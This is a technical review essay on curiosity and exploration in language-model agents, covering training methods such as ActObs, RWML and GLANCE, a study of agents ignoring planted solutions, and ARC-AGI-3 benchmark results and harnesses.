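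The average surprise per token, with reply tokens weighted by λ, is (surprise of the action tokens + λ × surprise of the reply tokens) / (number of action tokens + λ × number of reply tokens).

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary imitation, and ActObs uses λ = 1. The recordings already contain the replies and the model reads them anyway, so the change needs no new data and hardly any extra computation.

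The researchers trained two small open models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 recorded terminal sessions in which replies made up about 45% of the tokens. They then gave each version the same reinforcement learning on 2,392 other tasks, rewarding only success. As a control, they trained some models on the replies first and the actions afterwards.

Others continued to predict replies during reinforcement learning, using a method from *ECHO* (2026). ECHO adds the surprise of the replies, with a small weight, to the usual reinforcement-learning loss. The model already computes the probabilities needed to measure surprise when it processes a session, so this adds almost no computation.

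The test was Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks an agent solves in one attempt and the percentage it solves at least once in 16 attempts.

| Imitation stage | Reinforcement learning | 4B, 1 attempt | 4B, 16 attempts | 8B, 1 attempt | 8B, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | Standard | 5.6 | 18.0 | 12.3 | 23.6 |
| Replies, then actions | Standard | 5.3 | 16.9 | 11.9 | 23.6 |
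| Both together (ActObs) | Standard | 7.2 | 19.1 | 11.0 | 27.0 |
| Actions only | With ECHO | 5.9 | 18.0 | 9.6 | 25.8 |
| Both together (ActObs) | With ECHO | 5.9 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 24.7 |

Before reinforcement learning, ActObs had no advantage. Afterwards, the smaller ActObs model did better than the model trained on actions alone at every number of attempts. The larger ActObs model succeeded on 11.0% of single attempts, against 12.3% for the actions-only model, but solved 24 different tasks instead of 21. Raising λ likewise made the agents more likely to succeed at least once in eight attempts but less likely to succeed in any one.

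The gaps are mostly small. The standard errors are about 0.5 points for one attempt and 1.3 for 16, and they exclude variation between training runs. The clearest gain came on 225 code-editing tasks unlike any in the training data, where the smaller ActObs model solved 13.9% in one attempt, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on actions alone. ECHO's results were mixed. Adding it to the smaller ActObs model lowered the score on those tasks from 13.9% to 9.1%.

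Zhang and colleagues traced the difference to the imitation stage. At first, the updates that improved the prediction of actions pointed in nearly the same direction as those that improved the prediction of replies, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 20 training steps, the two directions were unrelated. After that, training on actions alone did not improve the prediction of replies, and by the end of the stage the model predicted replies worse than it had at the start.

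ActObs models also kept more policy entropy through reinforcement learning. Their entropy was the same as the other models' at the start of a command but higher in later parts, such as options and file paths. One agent changed the launch settings of QEMU, a computer emulator, one at a time until it found a memory configuration that worked, solving a task that the others failed.

Extra randomness alone did not reproduce this. The researchers raised the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, until the larger actions-only model had the same entropy as the ActObs model. Its success rates changed by at most 0.7 points, and it solved no additional tasks. ECHO produced the highest entropy but solved fewer tasks in 16 attempts than ActObs with standard reinforcement learning. Success seems to depend on which alternatives a model considers plausible, and an agent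 that can predict the results of its commands may judge plausibility better.

### Skipping what the agent can already predict

ECHO trains prediction alongside action. Reinforcement World Model Learning (RWML) trains it beforehand, a contrast that researchers also draw in *Co-Evolving Acting and Forecasting for Language Agents* (2026). In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), a team from Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College trained agents as follows:

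1. The agent attempts tasks, and the researchers split the records into single steps, each with a history, an action and the state that followed.
2. A separate model, trained on a tenth of the steps, predicts the outcome of each remaining step ten times. If it is consistently right, the step counts as easy, and the researchers keep it with a probability of only 0.1.
3. The agent reasons about each step that remains and writes a prediction of the next state.
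4. It earns a reward of 1 if the prediction is close enough in meaning to the real state, as judged by a model that converts texts into vectors, and 0 otherwise.

About 30% of the steps counted as easy, and the filter cut their share of the training data to about 4%. This applies the principle that predictable observations teach little, but to whole steps instead of single tokens.

The team tested agents on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks, and τ²-Bench, a simulation of customer service. The table gives average success rates in percent.

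| Training | ALFWorld | τ²-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0 | 31.9 |
| Predicting the next state word for word | 2.8 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 32.6 | 38.8 |
| Task reward | 81.0 | 38.0 |
| Word-for-word prediction, then task reward | 80.4 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 87.9 | 43.7 |

Word-for-word prediction made the agents worse. This may not contradict ActObs, because this version trained the model on the environment's replies alone, whereas ActObs trained it on replies and actions together. The ActObs control that learned the replies first also did no better than training on actions alone. Because the environment could phrase the same state in several ways, a token-level loss penalizes the model for surprising wording as well as surprising content. RWML's reward ignores most differences in wording.

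### Rewarding an agent for being surprised

ActObs, ECHO and RWML train an agent to predict, but none rewards it for going where its predictions fail. *What You Think Is What You See* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) adds such a reward for agents that work from images. In its method, GLANCE, the agent writes down what it expects to see next, for example that a box and its target will be in the same row. A small network, the projector, translates the model's internal state at the end of this prediction into image features. A slowly changing copy of the agent's vision network extracts the real features from the next image. The squared difference between the two sets of features serves as a loss that trains the vision network and is also added to the agent's reward.

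A 3-billion-parameter model trained with curiosity and only sparse task rewards averaged 0.80 across five kinds of task, compared with 0.76 for the same training without curiosity. The largest gain was in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, where the success rate rose from 0.61 to 0.74. With denser rewards, curiosity raised the average from 0.81 to 0.86.

The projector learned so quickly that the reward soon vanished, an effect the researchers call "curiosity drain". To restore the reward, they reset the projector to random weights whenever its loss stopped changing. A reset makes familiar scenes surprising again, so part of the renewed reward comes from the projector's forgetting rather than from anything the agent has yet to learn. Because the reward is a prediction error, a GLANCE agent could also get stuck watching unpredictable noise, such as television static.

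### Agents that find the answer and ignore it

A curious agent should also notice something important that it was not looking for. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, tested whether agents do by planting complete solutions in the environments of three benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the solution was a file named solution.sh in the agent's working directory. In AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, the help text listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". They counted how often agents came across the solution and how often they then opened it, ran it or called it.

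| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it tried to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover three models, and both columns show percentages of all runs. On Terminal-Bench, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b tried to use the solution in 46% of the runs where it had seen the solution. On AppWorld, it read the help text in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

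The agents could use the solutions. When the researchers told gpt-oss-120b to look for the file and run it, it did so in 95% of runs, and its success rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 56% to 82%. To check whether agents avoided the file as a possible trap, the researchers had another model classify the agents' reasoning in the three turns after each sighting, and it found no case of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, in at least 97% of the runs where agents saw the solution and did not act on it, their reasoning never mentioned it. On Terminal-Bench, when gpt-oss-120b did not act on the solution, it mentioned it about as often as it did not.

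A model's written reasoning may omit some of what affects its choices. A model trained not to cheat could also ignore a file called solution.sh without mentioning it, but renaming the file README.md, which agents routinely open, left the rate at about 37%.

Raising the reasoning effort of gpt-oss-120b from low to high increased the share of discovered solutions it tried to use from 18% to 46%. A prompt telling it to investigate every file it found raised its use of the solution from 23% to 37% of runs and its success on the original tasks from 40% to 44.5%. Changing the sampling temperature made almost no difference. A dedicated file-editing tool made the agent better at fixing bugs but less likely to look at the solution. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents with such a tool fall back on habits learned in training instead of examining their surroundings.

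Narrow training had a similar effect to training on actions alone. The researchers trained one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a wider range of terminal tasks. On the original AppWorld, the narrow model solved more tasks in one attempt (43.8% against 34.7%) but slightly fewer within ten attempts (62.0% against 64.3%). When the researchers planted solutions, the narrow model was less likely to use one at least once in ten attempts (27% against 42%). Three attempts to train curiosity directly, including one that removed and restored files while the agent worked, made no difference. All the models date from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may behave differently.

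### Is sampling the same as curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, use this result in a broader argument. The group includes Schmidhuber, who proposed the first curiosity rewards. They argue that current language-model agents explore "stochastically" by drawing varied outputs from a fixed model, and that the word "curious" should apply only to systems that meet these requirements:

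1. The agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. Its predictions improve during the task because of what it observes.
3. It chooses actions partly by how much they should improve its predictions.
4. The improvement lasts after the observations have left the context window, the limited amount of text a model can read at once.
5. In open-ended work, the agent decides for itself what to investigate.

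An agent that meets the first four conditions is curious within a domain that people give it. The paper's example is an agent studying a new material. An agent that samples generates many ideas, tests them in any order and adds the failures to its context. A curious agent keeps several hypotheses, predicts the result of each possible experiment under each hypothesis, and runs the experiment that best tells the hypotheses apart.

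By this standard, many methods that use the word "surprise" fall short. Some reward a language model for writing text that it finds improbable, but an agent can earn that reward with strange sentences and learn nothing about the world. Voyager builds up a lasting library of reusable skills, but it does not choose actions for what they would teach it. AlphaEvolve evolves programs to improve a score, but people define the problems it works on. WorldLLM comes closer, since it revises a list of written hypotheses about its environment and seeks out observations that they predict badly. A version of WorldLLM that rewarded learning progress did worse because the progress was hard to estimate.

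Amayuelas and colleagues consider three replies. The first is that a model already learns within a task because its predictions improve as its context fills up. They accept that this can meet the first two requirements, but the agent still chooses actions for the task reward and loses what it has learned when the context overflows. The second is that agents with tools interact with real environments. The researchers answer that interaction is necessary but not sufficient, citing Engländer and colleagues' finding that agents ignore what they discover. The third is that reinforcement learning updates the weights. These updates happen between training episodes, so they cannot help the agent respond to what it has just seen.

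The first reply is stronger than this answer suggests. A Kalman filter is also a fixed rule that maps past readings to an estimate, and its estimate improves with every reading. A language model with fixed weights could do something similar. The framework allows for this because predictions may be stored in notes or written hypotheses. The main difference between a curious agent and one that merely samples is therefore the third requirement, whether the agent acts in order to learn.

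The group proposes tests that don't require looking inside a model. An agent could predict the result of each action before taking it. Researchers could then check whether its predictions improve more than those of an agent that hasn't seen the observations, and whether the improvement remains after they clear the context but keep the notes. To test the third requirement, they could offer actions that are about equally useful for the task and see whether the agent prefers the more informative one.

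### Exploring games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests exploration more directly than most. It puts an agent in a simple grid-based game without giving it rules, instructions or a goal, so the agent must experiment to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Later levels recombine elements from earlier ones.

The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. According to *Schema* (2026), an agent that takes a actions on a level where people took h earns (h/a)² of the level's credit, up to a cap, and each level is weighted by its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people did therefore earns a quarter of the credit. In a six-level game, it would lose 3.6 points out of 100 by doing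 this on the first level and 21.4 by doing it on the last. Extra actions lose the fewest points early on, when exploration is also most useful. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that the penalty favours analysis and planning over trial and error. But the human baseline includes the actions people needed to learn the game, so an agent loses points only if it explores less efficiently than they did.

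Scores have risen quickly. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, report that the best verified score was 0.51% at launch and 7.78% in July. Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model 62.7%. This was with the standard harness, the software that passes observations to a model and lets it carry forward notes of its choice. The score was 99.9% with an adapter that also preserves the model's own reasoning between moves. The adapter's effect led Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, to credit the software. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the first perfect score in November. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, lists the latest results:

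| Model | Standard harness | Adapter that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Memory accounts for much of the difference between the columns. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it kept its reasoning and condensed long histories instead of losing them. An agent that forgets its experiments has to repeat them, which lowers its score.

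Explicit predictions also seem to help. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), agents attach a prediction to every batch of actions, so each batch tests a prediction. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% without it. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test it against everything they had observed, and use it to plan. The models scored 99% on the public games, though the researchers reran low-scoring games with a second model and kept the better result. In both systems, the agent can learn from a failed prediction that its account of the game is wrong.

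The public games may be too easy to show much. Liew (2026), in *Explore Before You Solve*, found that blind or repetitive actions could win all of them, ten in a single step, though random play scored zero. GPT-6 Astra's results come from a separate set of games that ARC Prize does not publish. ARC Prize reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and that it turned the games into compact logical rules and tracked their state in its own shorthand.

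These agents had no curiosity reward. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that ran without internet access on a single graphics card and scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard. The agent has no learned exploration policy and does not train on the test games. It tests hypotheses with short batches of actions and records confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that remain available beyond its context window. This approach meets the first, second and fourth of Amayuelas and colleagues' requirements fairly well, and its exploration does not depend on random choice.

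The third requirement is harder to judge from a score. An agent whose only goal is to win will also run informative experiments, because it has to understand the game to win. To find out whether an agent seeks information for its own sake, researchers would need to give it a choice between actions that serve the task equally well but differ in what they reveal.
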